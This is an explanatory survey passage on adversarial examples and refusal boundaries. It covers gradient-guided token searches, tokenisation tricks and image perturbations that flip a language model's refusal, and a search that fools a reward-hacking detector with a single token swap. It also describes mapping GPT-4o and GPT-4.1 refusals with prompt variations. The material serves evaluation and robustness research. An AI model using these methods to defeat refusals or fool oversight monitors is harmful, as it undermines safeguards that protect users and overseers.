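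A random-noise test is therefore a poor measure of robustness to deliberately chosen changes. If the boundary of a 10,000-input linear classifier is 1 unit away, random noise of length 20 will flip the label less than once in a million tries. In a language model's 4,096-number embedding, a random change would typically have to be about 64 times as long as the shortest effective one to flip a refusal, provided the refusal boundary is flat enough for the theorem to apply.

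Small changes can be dangerous even when the choice of changes is restricted. If the search is limited to a random 1% of the dimensions, the nearest boundary it can find is only 10 times farther away. Fawzi and colleagues illustrated this with a perturbation made entirely of copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions, sizes and intensities. The network labelled the perturbed image a pineapple, although a person could not tell it from the original.

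### When the boundary bends

The theorem extends to curved boundaries if they are smooth and do not bend too much. Fawzi and colleagues measure bending with balls. At each boundary point, they find the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays entirely on one side, and take the smaller of the two sides' balls. The curvature *κ* is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. The condition is

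*κ* × ‖*r*\*‖ ≤ (0.2/*ζ*₂) × (*m*/*d*)

and the price of allowing curvature is a somewhat looser pair of bounds, with the lower one multiplied by 0.875 and the upper one by 1.45. With more than two labels, the condition applies separately to the boundary with each nearby competing label, using the distance to that boundary. The corners where two such boundaries meet do not count, which is fortunate because corners can be infinitely sharp even in a linear classifier.

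In the example with *d* = 10,000 and *m* = 100, the condition requires the boundary to have a radius of at least 500 units. A search in the subspace travels about 10 units, almost all of it sideways. Over that distance, a boundary of radius 500 curves by about 10²/(2 × 500) = 0.1 units, which is small compared with the 1-unit gap. A search along a single random direction travels about 100 units sideways, so it requires a far flatter boundary.

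If the boundary bends sharply, the rule can fail in either direction. For example, a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions might have one label inside and another outside. From a point 3 units from the centre, the boundary is 2 units away, but almost every random direction misses the ball. From the centre, every direction reaches the boundary after 1 unit, so a random change needs to be no larger than the best one.

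The decision boundaries of real image networks seem to be flat enough in most directions for the prediction to hold. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 images each, using random subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions. On average, the measured distances were 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones. Their search method resembled DeepFool, so the measured distances may not be true minimums.

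They could not measure curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they plotted flat slices through the input space, each containing the shortest perturbation and one random direction. Except near the corners, the boundaries in these slices were nearly straight. However, the survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) shows slices through chosen, rather than random, directions where the boundary near an image is highly curved. A later section covers curved refusal regions in a language model's activations.

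### Searching along the manifold

Natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible images, most of which look like static. Researchers usually picture natural images as lying on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An on-manifold change turns one natural image into another, for example by thickening a pen stroke. An off-manifold change, such as adding faint speckle across a blank background, produces an image that would not occur naturally.

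Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, searched for on-manifold changes with a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image:

1. **Encode.** A companion network finds the latent code of the original image.
2. **Perturb.** The search changes the code slightly, and the generator produces the corresponding image.
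3. **Follow the gradient.** The search calculates how each number in the code affects the classifier's error on that image, and adjusts the code to increase the error.
4. **Repeat.** The search stops when the label flips. No number in the code may move more than 0.3 from where it started.

The search along the manifold found meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. But such a search can also move from a genuine 5 to a genuine 6, where the label should change. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class to prevent this. In the formal problem, the condition that the request must stay the same serves the same purpose.

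Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, used local tangent directions to approximate the manifold near an image. They nudged each number in the image's latent code and recorded how the generated image changed. Together, these changes span a flat space that approximates the manifold there. At each step of an ordinary attack, they kept only the part of the gradient within this space to search on the manifold, or only the part outside it to search off the manifold.

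Restricting the search makes the perturbation longer. In the previous section's straight-line example, the boundary was 4 units away, but if natural data varied only in *x*₁, an on-manifold change would need to be 6.67 units. The table gives the average distances that Shamir and colleagues found, as multiples of the distance for an unrestricted attack. The last column gives √(*d*/*m*), the multiple expected for a random subspace with as many dimensions as the manifold.

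| Images | Dimensions of image / manifold | Off-manifold distance | On-manifold distance | √(*d*/*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 / 16 | 1.03 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 / 128 | 1.01 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 / 3,584 | 1.02 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

On the two sets of photographs, the distance to a flip was about the same within the manifold as within a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. On digits, it was shorter within the manifold. Most of the extra distance may therefore come from having few dimensions to search. These figures are rough, because the on-manifold search took steps ten times as long as the other searches and stopped at the first flip, so it may have overshot the boundary. The manifold estimate for the photographs also used only two classes of image.

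The angle at which perturbations leave the manifold calls for similar caution. Stutz and colleagues made a dataset of letters by applying known transformations to 1,000 fonts, so they knew the manifold exactly. When they projected ordinary adversarial examples back onto it, they nearly always recovered the original image, so the perturbations had left at almost a right angle. But in a space with many dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to a surface with few dimensions. When Shamir and colleagues compared their perturbations with random vectors, the perturbations were closer to perpendicular only on CIFAR-10.

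### Why the boundary is close at all

The √(*d*/*m*) rule takes the shortest distance as given. Researchers have offered several explanations for why that distance is so short in ordinary networks. An early paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed it to linearity, because tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in a linear classifier's output.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the contribution of the image itself also grows with the number of pixels, so the relative effect of the change stays the same. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, and the changes needed to fool a linear classifier were just as visible as before. They also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples, using images with random noise on the left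 half and solid black or white on the right. The shortest way to flip a label was to repaint the right half.

Their own explanation is that the boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary. Suppose one class sits at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0). The boundary *x*₁ = 0 separates them and is 1 unit from each. The boundary *x*₁ + 10*x*₂ = 0 labels both points the same way but is only 1/√101, or about 0.1 units, from each. Both boundaries are equally accurate on natural data, because those data don't vary along *x*₂. Even if the data vary slightly in that direction, tilting the boundary barely affects accuracy. In one calculation, where the data's standard deviation along the tilting direction was a thousandth of that across the boundary, changing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees relabelled only 0.2% of the points.

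Tanay and Griffin produced such tilts by varying regularisation, a penalty on large weights that makes a classifier less likely to fit chance patterns in its training data. With a strong penalty, the direction their linear classifier used to separate 3s from 7s was only about 4 degrees from the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. Weakening the penalty increased the angle to about 83 degrees and caused more errors on new digits, and small noise-like changes were then enough to flip labels.

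They suggest that deep networks overfit in a similar way, but they tested only linear classifiers. One of their results also complicates the link to overfitting. After a standard rescaling of the pixels, the most accurate regularisation setting had an error rate of 1.2% but an angle of about 86 degrees. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

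A thin direction may also help a network predict the label. In the example above, suppose the two classes sit at (1, 0.01) and (−1, −0.01). The second coordinate now predicts the label perfectly, but a change of just over 0.01 reverses its prediction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature like this useful but non-robust. A feature *f* is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) has a positive average over the data, where the label *y* is +1 or −1. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so networks learn both robust and non-robust features.

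Ilyas and colleagues tested this by slightly perturbing each training image so that an ordinary network gave it a randomly chosen label, then relabelling the image to match. To a person, the results look like unaltered photographs with the wrong labels. A new network trained only on these images still classified ordinary test images with good accuracy, so the perturbations must have contained information useful for recognising real objects. In another experiment, they built a training set restricted to the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and ordinary training on that set produced a fairly robust network.

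Shamir and colleagues explain the short distance with their dimpled manifold model, in which training has two phases. The first moves the boundary close to the image manifold almost everywhere. The second adds shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The shortest path across the boundary then runs straight off the manifold, through the bottom of a dimple. This would also explain why the perturbations look like noise, since they point away from natural images of the other class as much as from images of the original class. On this view, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples.

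### Errors on the manifold

A network can also have nearby errors on the manifold itself. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied an artificial task where the manifold is known exactly. Each data point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which one. After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet a search that stayed on the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

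A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, and it classifies every point correctly only if all 500 of the numbers that set its shape are between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of them were outside that range. A random point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so the errors cancel out, but a search can find a point that lies mainly along the axes whose numbers are out of range. With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect boundary.

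Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task. If a classifier gets a fraction *p* of the inner sphere right, the average distance along that sphere to the nearest error is at most about *Φ*⁻¹(*p*)/√*d*, where *Φ*⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In 500 dimensions, the limit for a 1% error rate is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, only raises the limit to about 0.21, roughly double. The networks they trained came close to this limit.

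The limit applies only if the classifier makes some errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method can use a modest amount of data to produce a classifier for the two spheres that is near-perfect even against adversarial changes. It is also unclear how far results for spheres carry over to real images, whose manifold is not a sphere.

Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed, except in adversarially trained networks. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes a network makes on new natural data, and that vulnerability to off-manifold changes is a largely separate problem. The distance to the boundary could change without affecting the success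 rate at a single perturbation limit, but they reached the same conclusion from the average perturbation size on photographs of celebrities.

### Which observations separate the accounts

The mislabelled-image experiment is hard to explain by overfitting alone. If the perturbations worked only because of accidents in one network's training, a new network could not learn from them to recognise ordinary photographs.

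The experiment is less useful for deciding between the fragile-feature and dimple accounts. Shamir and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation in which the perturbed images form a shifted manifold, and training on the new labels bends the boundary back to nearly its original place. They think the two accounts may be complementary. The feature account better explains transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one network to fool another. Ilyas and colleagues expect transfer because networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile features, while Shamir and colleagues list it as their main unsolved problem.

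The evidence on how training affects the distance to the boundary is mixed. Shamir and colleagues found that the boundary of a CIFAR-10 network moved closer to test images during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, as their model predicts. But Mickisch and colleagues measured an early rise in distance, which does not fit that pattern.

Gilmer and colleagues' limit applies to errors on the manifold, so it cannot by itself explain why the nearest off-manifold errors are so close. Stutz and colleagues' results suggest that more data would reduce on-manifold errors but do little about off-manifold ones.

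The best-supported view is probably that networks rely on thin directions partly because those directions are predictive. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite examples that another researcher constructed without using fragile features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are, and proposes judging them across several kinds of training instead of classification alone.

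### Does text have a usable manifold?

For a chat model, an on-manifold change corresponds to a rewording that a person might plausibly write, while a string of gibberish is off the manifold. Natural prompts are a tiny fraction of all possible token sequences, but they are separate points, so a prompt has no tangent directions. The vectors a network computes from natural prompts might still have a recognisable geometry.

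In *CurvaLID*, Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a geometry to detect adversarial prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards. One of their measures is local intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions that data seem to have around a given point. It can be estimated from the distances between the point and its nearest neighbours. If *μ* is the average of these distances and *w* is the largest, the estimate is proportional to *μ*/(*w* − *μ*). For points spread evenly over a flat sheet, *μ* is two thirds of *w*, so the ratio is 2. In ten dimensions, *μ* is ten elevenths of *w*, so the ratio is 10.

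The other measure treats a prompt as a path from one word's vector to the next and asks how sharply it turns. For consecutive word vectors *u* and *v* at an angle *θ*, the curvature is

*θ* / (1/‖*u*‖ + 1/‖*v*‖)

so a turn between longer vectors, which the researchers take to carry more meaning, counts for more. This is the curvature of a prompt's path, and unlike the *κ* of Fawzi and colleagues it contains no information about the shape of a refusal boundary.

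Adversarial prompts had an average local intrinsic dimension of 19.5, compared with 3.5 for benign ones. Their curvature was 33% to 46% higher, depending on the word vectors and the layer. Local dimension calculated word by word, however, did not separate the groups, largely because the nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and common words such as articles. A single dimension calculated for the whole prompt mainly reflected its length.

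A small classifier using the local dimension and two curvature averages caught all the adversarial prompts in a test of about 2,500 prompts, and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the benign ones. If one prompt in a thousand were adversarial, it would flag about 16 benign prompts for each adversarial one. Methods that need no adversarial examples for training were about 90% accurate.

These results are weak evidence for a manifold of natural text. Yung and colleagues took their measurements inside a separate network, which they had trained to tell four collections of benign prompts apart. That network was not trained on adversarial prompts, which alone might explain much of the difference. In the word vectors before that network processed them, adversarial prompts had only about 10% more curvature than benign ones. The benign and adversarial prompts also came from different collections, so the detector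 may partly rely on differences in style between collections.

Even a reliable score of this kind would have limited use in a boundary search. It could reject prompts that look unnatural, but it could not generate natural rewordings or show which rewording would bring the model closer to changing its answer.

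## Searching over words, embeddings and images

The image algorithms can shrink a change until it only just crosses the boundary. This is impossible in text, where the smallest edit replaces, inserts or deletes a whole token.

The number of possible edits also grows very quickly with the number of tokens changed. Take a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, about the size of the one in Meta's first Llama models. The number of prompts that differ from it in exactly *k* positions is the number of ways to choose *k* positions out of 20, multiplied by 29,999*ᵏ*. That gives about 600,000 prompts for one substitution, 170 billion for two and 31 quadrillion for three. At a thousand prompts a second, testing them all would take ten minutes for one substitution, more than five years for two and nearly a million years for three.

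Even one edit can change what a text means. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie", which should change a sentiment classifier's label.

### Estimating a swap from the gradient

HotFlip uses the gradient to avoid testing every edit. The gradient with respect to a token's embedding shows how the model's error responds to a tiny move in each direction. HotFlip assumes that the response stays the same all the way from one token to another:

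estimated change = (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradients for every position, and estimating all 600,000 single substitutions then takes only simple arithmetic.

Ebrahimi and colleagues first applied this to single characters in a news classifier. Replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the label of an article about the Soweto township's 100th birthday from "World" (57% confidence) to "Science/Technology" (95% confidence). For longer edits they used beam search, which keeps several promising sequences of changes at each round (ten in their experiments) instead of only the best one. When the search could change up to 10% of an article's characters, it made the classifier at least 90% confident in a wrong label for more than nine articles in ten.

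Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, adapted the method to whole tokens in a prompt and added a check on the estimates:

1. **Score.** Compute the gradient at one position and take its dot product with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The old token's embedding can be left out, because subtracting it would lower every score by the same amount.
2. **Shortlist.** Keep the *k* tokens with the best scores. For sentiment, they tried *k* = 10 and *k* = 100.
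3. **Test.** Run the model with each shortlisted token in place, and keep the prompt that really does best.
4. **Repeat.** Compute new gradients and continue.

One search looked for words that would help a fill-in-the-blank model judge film reviews. For one model, RoBERTa, the best accuracy was 91.4%, reached by putting "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. The sensible phrase "this movie was" gave 85.2%. A search guided only by the model's output does not favor readable text.

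*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) describes how Zou and colleagues later adapted AutoPrompt's step to search for prompts that defeat refusals.

### A three-word example

Suppose a toy classifier adds the embeddings of the words in a three-word review to get a point (*u*₁, *u*₂), computes *f* = *u*₁ + *u*₂² − 1, and labels the review positive if *f* is above zero. In "a fine film", the embeddings are (0, 0) for "a", (0, 1) for "fine" and (1, 0) for "film". Their sum is (1, 1), so *f* is 1 and the label is positive. The gradient of *f* is (1, 2*u*₂), which is (1, 2) at this point.

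The search wants to lower *f*, and has three possible replacements for "fine":

| New word | Embedding | Difference from "fine" | Estimated change in *f* | Estimated new *f* | True new *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (0, −2) | (0, −3) | −6 | −5 | 4 |
| solid | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| decent | (−0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient ranks "superb" first, but that word makes the classifier more confident that the review is positive. Lowering *u*₂ reduces *f* only until *u*₂ reaches zero, and "superb" moves it to −2, where the squared term is large again. An image attack could stop partway, but a word attack can only move to points that correspond to words.

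A shortlist of one contains only "superb", and the search finds no flip. A shortlist of two also includes "solid", and a real forward pass shows that "solid" changes the label to negative. Since "a solid film" is still praise, the negative label is the classifier's mistake.

The forward passes correct the gradient's errors within the shortlist, but the search never tests a good token that the gradient ranks too low to be included. It can also miss two swaps that work only together, if each alone makes the score worse. Beam search reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

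### Relaxing the tokens and rounding back

Another approach, continuous relaxation, lets embeddings take any value during the search, not just the values of real tokens. It adjusts each embedding by gradient descent, as if it were an image, then replaces it with the nearest real token's embedding. A variant gives each position a weighted mixture of tokens, such as 60% "fine" and 40% "solid", and adjusts the weights. GBDA, one of the methods that Bhargava and colleagues list, works this way.

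The last step, rounding to the nearest real word, often undoes the flip. In the toy example, the shortest continuous change that reaches the boundary moves the middle embedding from (0, 1) to about (−0.35, 0.59), a distance of 0.54. The nearest real word to that point is "decent", but "a decent film" still scores 0.5, so the label doesn't flip. "Solid", which does flip the label, is 1.41 units from "fine". The continuous margin is less than half the distance to any word in the list that flips the label.

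Rounding also affects images, but it moves each pixel value by at most half a brightness level. Token embeddings are much sparser. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens provides only 30,000 points in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the nearest one may be far from where the search stopped. A relaxed search also usually changes several positions at once, so the rounding errors can add up.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, tried both approaches on the same model. Their detector reads the transcript of an AI agent's work and estimates the probability of reward hacking, or getting credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is graded. They looked for short token sequences that would get extreme scores. Gradient descent on continuous vectors reached a high score, but rounding the vectors to real tokens produced near-gibberish that no longer scored high.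 A search over real tokens, which used gradients to shortlist candidates and then tested each one on the detector, could push the score almost to 0 or 1. Swapping a single token raised one sequence's score from 0.003 to 0.877.

A search had also produced that starting sequence, so the result does not show that ordinary transcripts are one token from the boundary. When Belenky and colleagues had a language model rewrite the reasoning in 30 transcripts that the detector had correctly flagged, the detector still flagged 23 of them, though the average score fell from 0.891 to 0.617. For this detector, one well-chosen token had a larger effect than a typical rewrite of the reasoning, much as a chosen direction in image space has a larger effect than a random one.

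### The same text in different tokens

One kind of token edit changes how a prompt is split into tokens without changing its text. A tokeniser, the program that does the splitting, normally splits a given string in only one way, but the vocabulary usually allows others. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "revolution", which could be a single token, the four tokens "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", or ten separate letters. If every fragment were in the vocabulary, a ten-letter word could be split in 2⁹ = 512 ways, because each of the nine gaps between letters either is or isn't a break. The number of ways to split a prompt grows exponentially with its length.

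These edits have a character edit distance of zero, so a person would read the same request and the condition *q*(*x*′) = *q*(*x*) holds automatically. Steger and colleagues instead measure distance by counting the tokens that must be inserted to get from one split to the other, and they treat deletions as free.

A one-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions about the letters in words, answered 94% correctly when the text was split into tokens in the normal way and about 64% when it was split randomly. Accuracy fell to 6.1% when a search chose the worst split it could find for each question. Fine-tuning on randomly split text raised accuracy on these worst-case splits to 69.6%, with almost no effect on accuracy with the normal split.

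Spelling questions are probably an unusually sensitive test, because the split into tokens determines which letters the model receives together. On general multiple-choice questions, random splits typically lower an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score by two to seven percentage points. Steger and colleagues also cite earlier work in which alternative splits weakened safety training. Most users of a chat product can't choose the split, because the company's tokeniser processes the text they submit. But for someone running a downloaded model, the smallest token change that flips a refusal may leave the text itself unchanged.

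### Which outputs a prompt can reach

Instead of starting from one output and looking for the nearest flip, Bhargava and colleagues asked which outputs a short addition to the prompt can produce. They borrowed the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. For a starting text *x*₀, the reachable set *R*ᵏ(*x*₀) contains every output that the model gives for some added sequence of at most *k* tokens. A model is *k*-*ε* controllable on a dataset of starting texts and target outputs *y* if

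Pr[*y* ∉ *R*ᵏ(*x*₀)] ≤ *ε*

so that at most a share *ε* of the targets is out of reach.

To keep the problem manageable, they used greedy decoding and targets of one token. The starting texts were Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, and the added tokens went in front. For each target, they searched for a single token that would work, then for longer sequences of up to ten. They ran this on three models from 2023, Llama-7b, Falcon-7b and Falcon-40b, with three kinds of target:

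- **The word that really came next.** The searches reached it for at least 97% of 5,000 passages. This is the easiest test, because the true next word is often one that the model already considers likely.
- **The model's 75 likeliest next tokens.** The searches reached at least 85% of these, using 25 passages.
- **Tokens from anywhere in the model's ranking.** For Falcon-7b, the share was 46.4%. Among the tokens that the search did reach, unlikely ones needed about as many added tokens as likely ones, and some of the least likely needed four or fewer.

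All these shares are lower bounds, because a failed search does not prove that a target is unreachable. Bhargava and colleagues proved an upper bound for a single self-attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from different positions. If the existing text pulls the layer's output away from the target by more than *k* times a constant that depends on the layer's weights and the sizes of the embeddings, adding *k* tokens cannot correct it. The bound applies to one layer in isolation, so it does not limit what a full model can output.

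The study did not test refusals, so its figures do not show that 97% of refusals are within ten tokens of the boundary. It also counted only the next token, which may not determine the rest of an answer, and its searches could add any tokens, including ones that would change the meaning of a request.

The closest later work on newer models asks a different question. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate reachable sets by sampling inputs at random instead of optimising them. If there are *N* possible outcomes, the number of samples needed is

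*m* ≥ max(*N*, log(*δ*/*N*) / log(1 − *p*))

That many samples will include every outcome whose chance is *p* or more, with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For two outcomes, such as refusing and complying, 368 samples give 95% confidence of seeing every outcome with at least a 1% chance.

Cheng and colleagues asked three small models to write stories at a requested level of formality, from 0 to 1, and gave them feedback over five turns. When the request included no examples, none of the models covered the full range of formality from at least 90% of starting conversations. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Larger Qwen models covered more of the range, but the 14-billion-parameter version still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

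These results are compatible with the high figures from 2023. A ten-token string found by an optimiser has almost no chance of appearing in a random sample of ordinary requests, so the sampling guarantee doesn't cover it. *Controllable AI* (2026) overstates the finding when it says that, for Gemma3-4B given no examples, most of the range is provably unreachable by any allowed sequence of inputs. Cheng and colleagues had checked by hand that some input could reach each requested level, and their result applies to the requests and feedback templates they sampled. A refusal test based on sampled prompts can likewise miss a nearby flip that a targeted search would find.

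### Image inputs

Many chat models now accept images, which makes the search continuous again. In a common design, one network turns the image into vectors, and an adapter converts these into the same form as token embeddings. The language model then processes them alongside the text. Every step is differentiable, so anyone with the weights can compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the first-token logit gap. Methods developed for image classifiers therefore apply almost unchanged.

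In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that small image changes could control the output of early open models that accept images far more easily than the text searches then available. The smallest image change that flips a model's refusal may therefore be tiny even if a text search finds no short edit.

A distance measured on one model may also be a poor guide to the distance on another. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) covers more than 40 models and reports that image changes optimised to defeat safeguards on some rarely worked on others. This was surprising because perturbations often transfer between image classifiers and between text-only language models.

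Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation based on where the change enters. Two networks can compute exactly the same function even if the internal vectors of one are a rotated version of the other's. A change to the shared input then has the same effect on both, but a change to one network's internal vectors, copied into the other, points in an effectively random direction. With 4,096 dimensions, the copied change's effect averages about 1.2% of its original size and has the opposite sign half the time. The effect is this small for the same reason that the √*d* rule holds for random directions.

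One test of transfer between models used ten image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Perturbations of the image worked almost as well on new networks as on the ones they were made for, while perturbations of internal layers mostly failed, with occasional partial success at the first layer. Among language models, learned embeddings rarely had the same effect on an independently developed model. They carried over between fine-tuned versions of one model, whose activations for the same text were closely aligned (average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models).

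On this account, images behave more like internal vectors than like shared data, because each model's adapter translates them differently. Gupta and colleagues studied only models with adapters, so models that process text and images together from the start could behave differently. Real networks also differ from one another by more than a rotation.

Some image changes do transfer to commercial models. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports that changes made using ALBEF, a small open model, disrupted captions from Claude 3.5 in 67.7% of cases and from GPT-4o in 67.5%. A caption counted as disrupted if a separate model's score for how well it matched the image fell below a comparison value. This may not conflict with the earlier failures, since a caption can go wrong in many ways, while reversing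 a refusal requires a particular change in behaviour. Both commercial models are also now old.

### Keeping the meaning, and proving an edit is the smallest

A search over text must reject edits that change the request or make it nonsense. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a character edit only if the result was not a word in the vocabulary, so that readers would take it as a typing error. With these edits, people's median accuracy at labelling the articles fell only slightly, from 87.5% to 85.7%.

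Whole-word swaps needed stricter rules. The old and new words had to be the same part of speech and have embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The search could not replace common function words or swap one form of a word for another. Under these rules, it found label-changing swaps of one or two words for only 41 film reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. In one very negative review, replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the label.

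The low figure doesn't show that the other 98% had large margins. The rules also exclude most ordinary rewordings, such as reordering a sentence, so the search did not try them. Similar embeddings are an imperfect test of meaning, because opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts and can have similar embeddings. A search can penalize text to which a language model assigns low probability, but a fluent edit may still change the request. Each extra rule can make the smallest allowed edit longer, so an edit distance needs to be reported with the rules used to find it.

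A single-token edit that flips the answer is the smallest possible by token count. Proving that a two-token edit is the smallest means ruling out every single-token substitution, insertion and deletion. For the 20-token prompt above, that takes about 1.2 million tests, which is feasible on a small model. For a three-token edit, every two-token edit must also be ruled out, and the two-token substitutions alone number 170 billion. At that scale, showing that an edit is minimal generally requires a mathematical proof that covers many edits at once, which a later section discusses.

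Without such a proof, the result depends on how good the search is, and Carlini and colleagues showed that the search can be poor. They tested two search methods on GPT-2, a small early language model, using problems they knew had solutions. To build these problems, they took fragments of Wikipedia text that almost always lead to the same next token, as "Barack" leads to "Obama". They tried up to a million prefixes for each fragment and found some that produced a rare token instead, such as a closing bracket. The search methods then had to find any prefix of the same length that produced the same rare token.

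ARCA succeeded in 11.1% of cases and GBDA in 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, their success rates rose to only 30.6% and 9.5%. Later methods are better, but the same kind of test is useful for any new method.

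## Mapping where refusals change by varying prompts

The searches described so far look for a single nearby flip, and the efficient ones need the model's weights. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers can instead try many variations of a refused prompt and record how often the model still refuses. The results show how refusal varies around the prompt, not just where the nearest flip is. Answers alone can also guide a targeted search, as they do in label-only attacks on image classifiers. Davies and colleagues reported in 2026 that yes-or-no feedback was enough for this to work against deployed classifiers.

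### Twenty-five variations of each refused prompt

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, started from requests for malicious software and related text that two OpenAI models had refused. Heverin tested 25 variations of each request, changing features such as the role assigned to the model, the amount of detail requested or the hypothetical framing. The variations did not depend on the models' answers. Heverin labelled each answer by hand as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and counted either kind of compliance as a flip.

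| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused prompts at the start | 65 | 66 |
| Answers to variations | 1,625 | 1,649 |
| Refusals | 95.63% | 94.72% |
| Partial compliance | 0.98% | 1.70% |
| Full compliance | 3.38% | 3.58% |
| Starting prompts with at least one flip | 27.7% | 31.8% |

The flips were concentrated in a minority of prompts. If every variation had the same 4.37% chance of flipping GPT-4o's refusal, about 67% of the prompts would have flipped at least once in 25 tries. Only 28% (18 of 65) did, about four times each. GPT-4.1 shows the same pattern, with all 87 flips coming from 21 prompts. An average refusal rate of 95% therefore describes few of these prompts well, since most never flipped and the rest flipped on about one in six variations.

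The content of a request mattered more than its phrasing. Variations of requests for ransomware text, such as a note to a victim, flipped 16.0% of the time in GPT-4o and 24.0% in GPT-4.1. For code that records keystrokes, the rates were 6.7% and 9.3%, and requests for malware code never flipped in either model. The style of variation had a small effect, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.079 for GPT-4o and 0.088 for GPT-4.1.

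The differences between types of request may rest on few prompts. A single starting prompt produces 25 answers, and 4 and 6 flips in 25 answers would give the rates of 16% and 24%. Heverin also sorted the requests by keyword. The types of request ranked in the same order in both models, which is somewhat reassuring, but both models are now old.

Some variations also softened the request. One group added limits, such as asking for a description that nobody could act on, and another asked for concepts instead of procedures. A general explanation may be an acceptable answer to a softened prompt, so some flips could also mark where the policy boundary lies. The study's flip rates are better read as the combined effect of rewording and softening.

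### Refusal boundary entropy

Heverin summarises each neighbourhood with a number called refusal boundary entropy. It is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how mixed a set of outcomes is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers with outcome *i*, and the sum runs over refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. The entropy is 0 bits if all the answers have the same outcome and about 1.58 bits if the three outcomes are equally common.

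If 25 variations produce 23 refusals, one partial compliance and one full compliance, the shares are 0.92, 0.04 and 0.04. The refusals contribute 0.92 × 0.120 = 0.111 bits of entropy and the other two outcomes contribute 0.04 × 4.644 = 0.186 bits each, for a total of about 0.48 bits.

Entropy is useful only alongside the refusal rate, because it measures how mixed the answers are, not how harmful they are. With 23 refusals, one partial compliance and one full compliance, entropy is 0.48 bits. If the partial compliance becomes a full one, the answers are more harmful, but entropy falls to 0.40 bits. Entropy is also 0.48 bits with 23 full compliances, one partial compliance and one refusal.

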